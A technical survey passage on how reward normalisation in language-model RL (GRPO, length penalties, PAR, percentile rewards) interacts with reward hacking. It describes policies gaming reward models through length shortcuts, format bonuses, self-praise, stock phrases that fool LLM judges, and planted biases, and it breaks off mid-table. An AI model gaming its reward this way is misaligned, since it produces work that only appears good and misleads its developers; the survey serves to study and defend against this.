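If a penalty of $\beta$ points per token is added to keep answers short, dividing by the spread cancels $\beta$ in any group where every answer is wrong, just as it cancelled the coefficient of a bonus in the last section. Wrong answers of 600, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,200 tokens get advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82 for any positive $\beta$. The shortest wrong answer therefore gets almost as much reinforcement as the only correct answer in a mixed group of four, which has an advantage of about +1.73. The policy can keep shortening its wrong answers without ever solving the problem.

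Penalties can also cause trouble in groups that contain correct answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that a correct answer of above-average length may get a negative advantage. Suppose a penalty deducts 0.3 points for using the full token budget, and 15 of 16 answers are correct. If one correct answer uses half the budget and the other 15 answers each use an eighth, the longer answer gets an advantage of −0.18. The paper proposes choosing the penalty coefficient so that a top-scoring answer of average length keeps a non-negative advantage.

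### What DLER found

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested truncation, the bluntest length penalty, which gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed limit. When every answer in a group fails, truncation gives them all the same reward, unlike a per-token penalty, so the model learns nothing from that group. Early in training, all sixteen answers earned zero for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they ran over the limit.

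The team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, keeping the group mean as the baseline and changing only the divisor. When they divided by the group's spread, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers shortened. When they divided by the batch's spread, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points higher at a similar length. Hu and colleagues cite this comparison in support of REINFORCE++, but it covers only two training runs, and 3 points is about one question on the thirty-question test.

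Their explanation is that truncation makes rewards noisier and GRPO's advantages more biased. GRPO's extra weight on rare successes, including lucky guesses that finish before truncation, may also have contributed.

The full recipe, also called DLER, raises PPO's upper clipping limit and replaces prompts whose answers all earn the same reward. It recovered the lost accuracy and cut length by over 70%. Without the replacement, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. The team attributes this to easy prompts that the policy always answered correctly, but such prompts have zero advantages, so they can't directly push the policy towards short answers. Replacing them does give each update more prompts with nonzero advantages.

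### What ACOER found

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied graded length rewards in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps with groups of sixteen. Most of the runs below gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 points for brevity, and some added a length term for wrong answers.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
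| None | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Bonus for correct answers only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for correct answers only, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Same bonus, length term of 0.01 for wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |
| Same bonus, length term of 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| Same bonus, length term of 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |
| Length penalty of 0.3 on all answers, no bonus | 68.0% | 561 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

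All the runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, and the smallest coefficient was no safer than the largest. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising wrong answers for length is the main cause. The problem is that the push towards brevity doesn't fade as the answers in an all-wrong group approach the same length. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantages diverge to infinity in this case, but an advantage in a group of sixteen never exceeds 3.87, and in their own two-answer example it is always 1.

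Their experiments also support this explanation less than they first appear to. As printed, the reward formulas for the three runs with coefficients of 0.01 to 0.10 penalise short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of what the analysis assumes. Another method that collapsed, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length. If the formulas are accurate, the bonus for short correct answers may have caused much of the damage. That would fit the collapse of one of the two runs that used only that bonus. The penalty on all answers does penalise wrong answers for being long, and the collapse of training under it agrees with Yu's experiments in the last section.

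ACOER, the proposed method, rewards brevity only in correct answers. It compares each answer's length with a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers, and it lowers the bonus's weight when accuracy drops. It cut length by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy overall, though accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. One of two runs with a fixed bonus also stayed stable, so ACOER's single successful run is limited evidence that its adjustments prevent collapse.

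Lowering the weight also has no effect in groups where all the answers are correct and equally well formatted, because the division cancels the weight. *APR* (2026) avoids this problem by training only on groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

Another solution is to stop dividing the reward by its spread. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) does this with a leave-one-out baseline, giving a correct answer the reward $1 - \alpha f$ and a wrong one zero. Here $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how an answer's length compares with that of other correct answers to the same prompt, so hard problems may still get long solutions. Every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Without the division to cancel $\alpha$, developers can use it to choose how much to shorten answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 100 training steps cut length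 by about half on GSM8K with similar accuracy, by 30% on MATH with a loss of one point, and by 16% on AIME 2024 with a slight gain.

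## How does normalisation interact with formatting and keyword exploits?

Length varies by degrees, but a bulleted list, a bold heading or a stock phrase is either in an answer or not. If the reward gives such a feature an undeserved bonus, per-prompt centring keeps the bonus, though the feature becomes more common only slowly while it is rare. Dividing by the spread of the rewards can make this happen many times faster when the answers are otherwise about equally good. Once every answer has the feature, neither method trains the policy to drop it, and only changing the reward can remove the bonus.

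### The push on a feature that is present or absent

Let $\phi$ be 1 if an answer contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy includes the feature with probability $p$, and the reward adds a bonus $w$ for it. If a single logit controls the feature, its score function is $\phi - p$. When the feature has no connection with quality, the expected push on the logit with centring alone is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w\phi, \phi) = w\,p(1-p).$$

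In a very large group, the bonus has a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the answers differ in nothing else, dividing by this spread gives a push of

$$\frac{w\,p(1-p)}{w\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

If a feature appears in 1% of answers and earns a bonus of 0.1, centring alone gives a push towards the feature of about 0.001. When the centred rewards are also divided by their standard deviation, the push is about 0.1 whatever the size of the bonus.

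Answers usually differ in quality as well. If quality varies independently of the feature, with standard deviation $s_q$, the push after division becomes

$$\frac{w\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{s_q^2 + w^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The table uses a bonus of 0.1. The last column gives the training time it takes for the feature to go from appearing in 1% of answers to 50%, if training follows the exact gradient.

| Method | Spread of quality | Push at 1% | Push at 50% | Time from 1% to 50% |
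|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring alone | Any | 0.001 | 0.025 | 1,080 |
| With division | 1 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 1,080 |
| With division | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.224 | 110 |
| With division | 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.490 | 23 |
| With division | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 20 |

Real differences in quality therefore reduce the effect. A small bonus is most dangerous on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good, which may happen on easy prompts or late in training.

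Real groups are small, so a rare feature is often missing from them. If 1% of answers have the feature, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain it. When exactly one answer has it and nothing else differs, the group's average push is 0.011 with centring alone and 0.33 with division by the standard deviation as well. Averaged over all groups, including those without the feature, the push is 0.0009 and 0.026 respectively, a ratio of about thirty. A training step with 128 prompts would still include about ten groups with the feature, so the policy has regular chances to learn it.

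### After every answer has the feature

As $p$ approaches one, $p(1-p)$ and the push both approach zero. Once every answer has the feature, it contributes nothing to the advantage, so the reward neither strengthens nor removes it.

Until then, equally good answers without the feature get negative advantages, and spread division can make these large however small the bonus is.

Correcting the reward late in training doesn't quickly remove the phrase. Suppose 99% of answers contain it and developers change the bonus of 0.1 into a penalty of 0.1. With centring alone, the push against the phrase is only 0.001, as weak as the push that first spread it, because in most groups every answer contains the phrase and there is nothing to compare it with. Removing the bonus without adding a penalty gives no push. A KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the starting model, but its pull on the logit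 is also proportional to $p(1-p)$. Returning to an earlier checkpoint may therefore be quicker than training the phrase away.

A reward curve that levels off can thus mean that the policy has fully adopted an exploit. The bonus adds $wp$ to the average reward, and this contribution stops growing when $p$ reaches one, even though every answer still receives the undeserved points.

Another exploit may be spreading while the reward curve looks flat. Suppose half the answers contain a feature with a bonus of 0.5, and half, independently, contain another with a bonus of 0.02. If nothing else differs, dividing by the standard deviation gives the smaller bonus a push of 0.02. Once every answer has the feature with the larger bonus, that push rises to 0.5, because the smaller bonus is the only difference left. Yet even if the second feature spread to every answer, the average reward would rise by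 only 0.01. Counting how often such features occur, and measuring quality separately, would reveal exploits that barely move the reward curve.

A small test from 2026 shows how much a policy can deteriorate before its reward levels off. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem. The reward depended only on whether the model put its final answer inside the requested tags.

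| Training step | Correct format (the reward) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

Most of the accuracy disappeared in the first 20 steps, while the reward was still rising. If all problems were equally easy to format, about 98% of groups would contain only correctly formatted answers by step 40. The reward then gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy stayed low.

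Format rewards don't have to cause this collapse. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5% and correct formatting rose from 39.0% to 83.8%. Each result comes from a single run evaluated on 50 problems.

A related run shows how formatting can also inflate a measure of accuracy. Its reward counted a correct number only if it appeared inside the tags. This score rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but correct formatting also rose, from 41.7% to 89.0%. Scored on the last number in each answer, whether or not it was inside the tags, the trained model was 28.2% accurate, against 26.5% for an untrained model.

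### How common are format bonuses in reward models?

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured format bonuses directly. For each feature, they compared 200 answers that had it with versions that had it removed, and recorded which version each reward model or judge preferred. They split ties evenly, and a preference rate of 50% would mean no overall preference.

| Reward model or judge | Bold text | List | Emoji | Link |
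|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

Both versions answer the same prompt, so centring preserves these preferences. Some of them may be legitimate, because a list can make an answer easier to read. In the human comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined, people also preferred answers with bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did.

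These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a feature, but not how many points it gives for that feature. A preference that appears in 98% of pairs but is worth only 0.01 points may therefore be harmless when normalisation only centres the rewards, but important when it also divides them by their spread.

Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues first removed all comparisons containing bold text or lists from a training set of about 71,600 pairs. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected one didn't. Adding about 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0% and, in a separate run, the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

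Policies trained on biased reward models used more bold text and lists. This happened with PPO, despite its per-prompt baseline, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers. The increase was greater when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to judge than when DPO used one fixed set, probably because the policy could keep building on what had already scored higher.

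Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that language-model judges sometimes accept fixed phrases with no real content as correct answers. One of their training runs collapsed into producing such phrases.

### Planted biases in rubric-based training

It is hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting a natural bias, because the true quality of its answers is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added biases to the reward deliberately. One language-model judge scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 points if the answer had a chosen feature. The policy trained on the total, and the researchers tracked the rubric score separately as a measure of quality.

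Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. On each dataset they did four runs, each with a reward bonus for a different feature: certain words, a rigid format, a blessing or reassuring tone, or self-praise. Six of the eight runs showed reward hacking. The policy did not learn to exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to those features being rare in such answers. This is consistent with training reinforcing a rare feature only weakly, though longer training might have changed the result.

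They dated the onset of hacking to when the average bonus reached roughly a fifth of its maximum and the feature had also become common among the highest-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above one means it appeared more often in successful ones. The last column gives the trained policy's score on IFBench for the VerInstruct task and on HealthBench for the HealthBench task.

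| Dataset | Planted bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
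| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

On each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature was more closely associated with success. The covariance formula suggests that this is because rewarding quality also reinforces the feature if good answers tend to contain it, and counteracts the bonus if they tend not to. But six runs are too few to separate this explanation from the effect of the feature's initial frequency, which also influences how strongly training reinforces the feature. The odds ratio also mixes answers to different prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts call for the feature.

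All six policies scored lower than those trained without a planted bonus. The three VerInstruct policies also scored below the original model's 31.7. On HealthBench, only the self-praise policy scored below the original model's 42.8. The other two improved slightly, but by less than half as much as policies trained without the bonus.

A benchmark judged by another language model did not reliably reveal the damage. The VerInstruct policy that learned self-praise had the lowest IFBench score of all, yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policies exploited.

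They also varied the size of the bonus, which gives some indirect evidence about normalisation. For the planted words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The size of the bonus mattered less once the words were established. Their prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 29, 18 and 20 steps respectively. For the format on VerInstruct, prevalence rose from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps with every bonus.

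Wang and colleagues attribute the format's slow uptake to its difficulty. When they asked Qwen3-4B to use each feature, it managed the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. This explains why the format became common more slowly than the words, but not why tripling the bonus made no difference. Dividing by the spread of rewards in a group could explain that, because it largely cancels the size of a bonus that causes most of the spread. Every run used GRPO, so the experiment can't show whether centring alone would have restored the bonus's influence. The prevalence figures are also rough, since the team measured them among the highest-scoring answers, which the bonus helps to select.

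### Changing the reward model

The simplest way to reduce a format bonus is to identify the feature and train the reward model to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues did this by adapting ODIN's two outputs, replacing length with the number of bold words or list items. Their reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 54.5%, with little change in its accuracy on other comparisons. Deleting all training pairs with bold text or lists also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

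Both methods require developers to know which features to look for. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't. It divides the causes of a preference into how well an answer responds to its prompt and "artifacts", features that would raise the reward model's score under any prompt. Ordinary training pairs don't separate the two, because both answers are usually on topic. If 80% of preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can predict 80% of the preferences by counting tokens, without using the prompt.

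Their remedy adds answers written for other prompts. For each training example, they draw two other examples at random, which supplies four off-topic answers. They then create 14 new comparisons under the original prompt:

- In eight comparisons, one of the two original answers faces an off-topic answer, and the original answer wins.
- In the other six, two off-topic answers face each other, and the label is a tie.

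A bold heading in an off-topic answer no longer predicts success. Suppose 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones have a bold heading, independently of each other. In ordinary pairs where only one answer has a heading, that answer wins 69% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model whose only feature is the heading would learn a bonus of 0.81 points. Adding the six ties for each example to the training data reduces the best-fitting bonus to 0.11.

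The bonus doesn't reach zero in this calculation because the original pairs remain in the training set. A reward model could rank all the new comparisons correctly and still favour headings in on-topic answers, because only the original pairs compare two answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues present a proof that the method removes the influence of artifacts, but it doesn't rule this out. In practice, the method relies on the reward model learning to ignore a feature in general, not only in off-topic answers.

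They tested this by planting a stock opening phrase in 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to newly generated answers and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers. The ordinary model favoured answers with the phrase, while the model trained with RRM was less affected.

The full experiment began with 700,000 pairs. Most of the added comparisons were too easy, so the team kept only those that an existing reward model got clearly wrong, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and programming, where developers could use correctness checks instead.

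They also trained policies with DPO and compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. RRM raised the length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and the uncorrected rate from 41.1% to 43.3%. The average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties barely changed the corrected rate (51.7%), so the comparisons between on-topic and off-topic answers probably produced most of the gain. This may be because the filtering kept cases in which an off-topic answer had features attractive enough to mislead the existing model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by a separate team, also reports that RRM's approach was effective.

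*HARVE* (2026) corrects a reward model without retraining it. The method compares the model's internal activations on good and hacked answers, finds directions associated with hacking, and removes them from the final scoring layer. On 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of hacking, eight reward models failed severely on some kinds, and the edit made them more robust. The edit needs only a few examples, but developers must still choose which kinds of hacking to include.

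These remedies can correct an error that normalisation cannot, because they use information that a group's scores don't contain. An answer can score one point higher than another because of better reasoning or because of a bold heading. Subtracting a baseline keeps that lead and dividing by the spread rescales it, but neither step distinguishes the two causes. RRM adds comparisons in which the heading is present but the answer doesn't address the prompt, so the reward model can learn that the heading alone deserves no credit. Corrections to the advantages also need evidence beyond the scores to tell an exploit from a real improvement.

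Normalisation still affects how much a partial correction helps. With centring alone, reducing the heading's bonus from 0.81 to 0.11 points makes the push towards headings about seven times weaker. If rewards are also divided by their spread, the push stays the same in groups where the answers are otherwise equal, because the division cancels the change in the bonus's size. The RRM experiments used rank-based selection or DPO, so they did not test this combination.

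## Does a bounded reward measured from a per-prompt reference reduce hacking?

A bounded reward can reduce hacking, but in experiments so far it has mainly delayed it. The method scores each answer relative to a reference for its prompt, then applies a function that levels off at high scores. Each extra point at the high end then adds less reward, which weakens the incentive to reach extreme scores. But the function preserves the ranking of answers, so an exploit that scored higher than the honest answers still gets a higher reward. Dividing rewards by their spread within a group can also restore much of the incentive that the function removed.

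### Subtracting the scores of reference answers

The simplest use of a reference involves no curve. In the method of Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, the starting model writes $k$ answers to every prompt before training, and the reward model scores them. During PPO, the reward for a new answer is

$$r_{\text{con}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{ref}}).$$

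The reference reward is the same for every new answer to the prompt, so it is an ordinary baseline, and subtracting it changes neither the expected gradient nor the optimal policy. An exploit that scores one point above another answer before the subtraction still scores one point above it afterwards.

Shen and colleagues report that PPO with contrastive rewards outperformed ordinary PPO on Llama 7B. GPT-4 judged the answers, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The contrastive policy won on 32.4% of harmlessness prompts and ordinary PPO on 14.7%. When a public reward model scored the answers instead, the contrastive policy won 54.4% and 51.8% of comparisons on two conversation datasets, and 74.0% on summaries.

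Their explanation is that subtracting the reference reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. In their analysis the reward is 0 or 1, and the reward model passes a bad answer with probability $c_0$ and fails a good one with probability $c_1$. The expected contrastive reward contains the factor $1 - c_0 - c_1$, which shrinks as these error rates rise. But a good answer has an expected reward of $1 - c_1$ and a bad one $c_0$, so the gap between them is $1 - c_0 - c_1$ with or without the subtraction.

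As printed, the theorem also fails at the start of training. The policy's answers and the reference answers come from the same model at that point, so the expected contrastive reward is zero. But if 80% of answers are good and both error rates are 10%, the theorem's formula gives 0.18.

A change of scale is a more plausible reason for the gains. The PPO implementation that they started from divides rewards by a running standard deviation. They found that this slowed learning and removed it, then multiplied the contrastive reward by

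$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of } r}{\text{running mean of } r_{\text{con}}}.$$

If the raw rewards average 5 and the contrastive ones 1, then $\lambda = 5$ and every within-prompt difference becomes five times as large. For the optimal policy, this is the same as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by five. $\lambda$ also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero level, since adding 5 to every raw score would double it to 10. The contrastive policy may therefore have done better because it optimised the reward harder.

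On summaries, the lead over PPO grew from 3 percentage points with one reference answer to 28 with five. One reference answer is already a valid baseline, so extra ones can only reduce noise or alter $\lambda$. Each test used about 100 prompts, so chance may explain part of the trend.

### Why a curve needs a reference

A prompt offset $c$ no longer cancels once the reward passes through a nonlinear function $f$, because $f(r_1 + c) - f(r_2 + c)$ generally depends on $c$. In the first section, the two tax answers scored 5.0 and 4.0, and the two poems scored −2.0 and −3.0. Both gaps are one point, but the sigmoid $\sigma$ shrinks the tax gap to 0.011 and the poem gap to 0.072. The poem gap then counts more than six times as much, only because its prompt has a different offset.

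Subtracting a reference reward for each prompt from its scores removes this distortion. The human-written answers in that example averaged 4.5 on the tax question and −2.5 on the poem. After subtracting these values, the sigmoid gives a gap of 0.245 on both prompts. With the sigmoid, the choice of reference changes the objective, because it determines where on the scale a higher score increases the bounded reward most.

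### Deriving the two curves

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive their curve from a goal. They want the policy to write the answers that the starting model would write, given that people consider them good. By Bayes' rule, with an exponent that sets how strongly training should favour good answers, the target is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

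Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty leads to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$, up to a normalising factor. The two policies agree if $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. If "good" means that a person would prefer the answer to a chosen reference answer, the Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability, and the reward becomes

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

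Preference as Reward (PAR), the method of Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leaves out the logarithm and averages over $M$ reference answers from the starting model:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The sigmoid of the difference between a new answer's reward and a reference answer's reward is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer. It lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has an upper bound of 0 and no lower bound.

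The table shows how much each curve pays for one extra point of raw reward, measured from a single reference.

| Score relative to the reference | Raw reward | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −6 to −5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| From −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.620 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| From 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both give almost no extra reward for improving an answer that is already far above the reference. The log-sigmoid still gives nearly full credit for improving an answer far below the reference, while the sigmoid gives very little.

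The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both increase everywhere, so neither can reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt, but they can change how training trades one prompt against another. Suppose a stock phrase raises strong answers to three prompts from 5 to 6 but lowers an answer to a fourth from 1 to 0. The total raw reward rises by 2, so training favours the phrase. The sigmoid total falls by 0.22 and the log-sigmoid total by 0.37, so training with either discourages it. But the sigmoid is steepest at 0, so it strongly rewards a phrase that raises ordinary answers from 0 to 1.

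### Evidence for the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using 220-million-parameter reward models. For helpfulness, the reference reward was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

Bounding the reward also makes it smaller, so at a fixed $\beta$ the policy may move less from its starting point. "Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" therefore trains policies under many values of $\beta$ and compares those with similar KL divergence. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model learned from the same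 human comparisons as the one used to train the policies, so the two could share some biases.

Counts of two known exploits provide more direct evidence. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward overused lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward kept telling users to consult a professional. Both patterns were much less common with the log-sigmoid.

Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, which gives further reason to doubt that the gains from contrastive rewards came from the reference. Applying the curve with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than the raw reward.

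The log-sigmoid can also be used to combine scores. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum of the two log-sigmoids is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each property, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, but training on the log-sigmoids with $\beta = 1$ favours the balanced answer by a factor of $0.81/0.4455 \approx 1.8$. In PPO runs on both properties, the log-sigmoid outperformed a weighted sum by the most at high KL, where the policies trained on raw rewards had begun to deteriorate.

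### Evidence for PAR

Fu and colleagues tested PAR with PPO on Gemma2-2B, mainly on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The reward model matched about 70% of held-out preferences. The KL penalty was weak (0.005), and ordinary training failed badly. When asked for slides on chips in aerospace, the policy produced phrases such as "enchanting architectural mosaics".

The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

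| Reward used in PPO | Win rate after one epoch | MT-Bench after one epoch | Win rate of best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 50.0% |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 | 70.5% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 | 69.9% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 69.0% |
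| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 69.4% |

Every method reached about the same peak, and PAR's advantage was that it stayed there. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance and that hacking is unavoidable if training lasts long enough, so its practical benefit is to give developers a longer period in which they can stop training safely. In their abstract, they claim a lead of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods on AlpacaEval 2, but the lead over minimum–maximum rescaling was 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction.

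Some of the benefit may come from slower optimisation. The runs that collapsed in this comparison did so once their average proxy reward reached about 6, and the PAR run never reached that level. Minimum–maximum rescaling, which is linear and so preserves the relative sizes of reward gaps, also prevented collapse in the first epoch. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped the run trained on raw reward. But in a second epoch the rescaled run deteriorated and the PAR run did not, which suggests that PAR's curve has a benefit beyond reducing the reward's scale.

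Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean. As the policy's scores rise, the ceiling rises with them.

The tests of the reference gave clearer results. Sigmoid-shaped curves achieved higher win rates on centred than on uncentred rewards. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, while a plain sigmoid with no reference did much worse. A steeper sigmoid centred three points above the reference learned slowly at first and later showed hacking, so a bound does not prevent hacking if the curve flattens in the wrong place. Separately, the reward model's predicted preference probabilities matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements only up to about 80%, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference. PAR's reward is already flattening at that score.

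Two theorems in the paper add less support. One bounds the variance of the return by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, but the experiments used $\gamma = 1$, for which the bound is infinite. The other shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among rewards whose expected value equals the sigmoid, so it doesn't compare the sigmoid with the raw reward or with other curves.

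### Why the two papers disagree about the log-sigmoid

Fu and colleagues list the log-sigmoid among the methods that fail to prevent hacking, while Wang and colleagues found that it reduced hacking. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions suggest. In the PAR experiments, the log-sigmoid run ended at 47.6%, compared with 0.1% for the raw-reward run, and its best checkpoint scored highest of all.

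The remaining difference may come from how strongly each method optimised the reward. Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, whereas the PAR experiments compared methods after equal training with one weak KL penalty. At the same reference, the log-sigmoid is always steeper than the sigmoid, and twice as steep at the reference itself. The log-sigmoid also used a higher reference, the 85th percentile, whereas PAR used typical answers. If that reference is one point higher, a small improvement to an answer three points above a typical one raises the transformed reward 2.6 times as much under the log-sigmoid as under PAR. A fair test would give both curves the same reference and vary the KL penalty for each.

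### Rewards based on percentiles

PAR asks how confidently the reward model prefers an answer to the reference answers. A percentile reward counts only how many it beats. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define this "calibrated reward" as

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

An answer that outscores 84% of the starting model's answers to the same prompt gets a calibrated reward $C$ of 0.84, whatever the prompt or reward model. $C$ depends only on the order of the scores, so the prompt's offset and the scale don't affect it. Balashankar and colleagues show that training on $C$ with a KL penalty maximises the win rate against the starting model, as measured by the reward model, minus that penalty. They also report that calibration reduces reward hacking.

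If no two answers have equal scores, the starting model's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The normalising factor of the ideal policy is then the same for all prompts:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a bounded reward measured from a per-prompt reference and subtracts $\beta \log Z$ as a second baseline. This second baseline becomes accurate as the policy approaches the optimum.

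Percentiles have a weakness of their own. Suppose the starting model gives an exploit 1% of the time and honest answers, all with equal scores, the rest of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-sigmoid's reference at the honest score, the ideal policy uses the exploit this often:

| Exploit's lead in points | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | PAR | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 60% |
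| 1 | 99.6% | 31% | 9% | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 91% | 60% | 60% |

The percentile reward limits the effect of a huge lead, but like dividing by the spread, it discards the size of the gap, so a tiny lead has the same effect. PAR keeps small leads small and limits large ones, though an exploit with a ten-point lead still spreads to most answers.

### Dividing a bounded reward by its spread

GRPO's division weakens the bound when all the answers in a group score well above the reference. The rewards are then nearly tied, and the division stretches their differences back to full size. Here are four answers under three treatments:

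| Score above the reference | Raw reward, GRPO | Sigmoid, centring only | Sigmoid, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.34 | −0.0041 | −1.64 |
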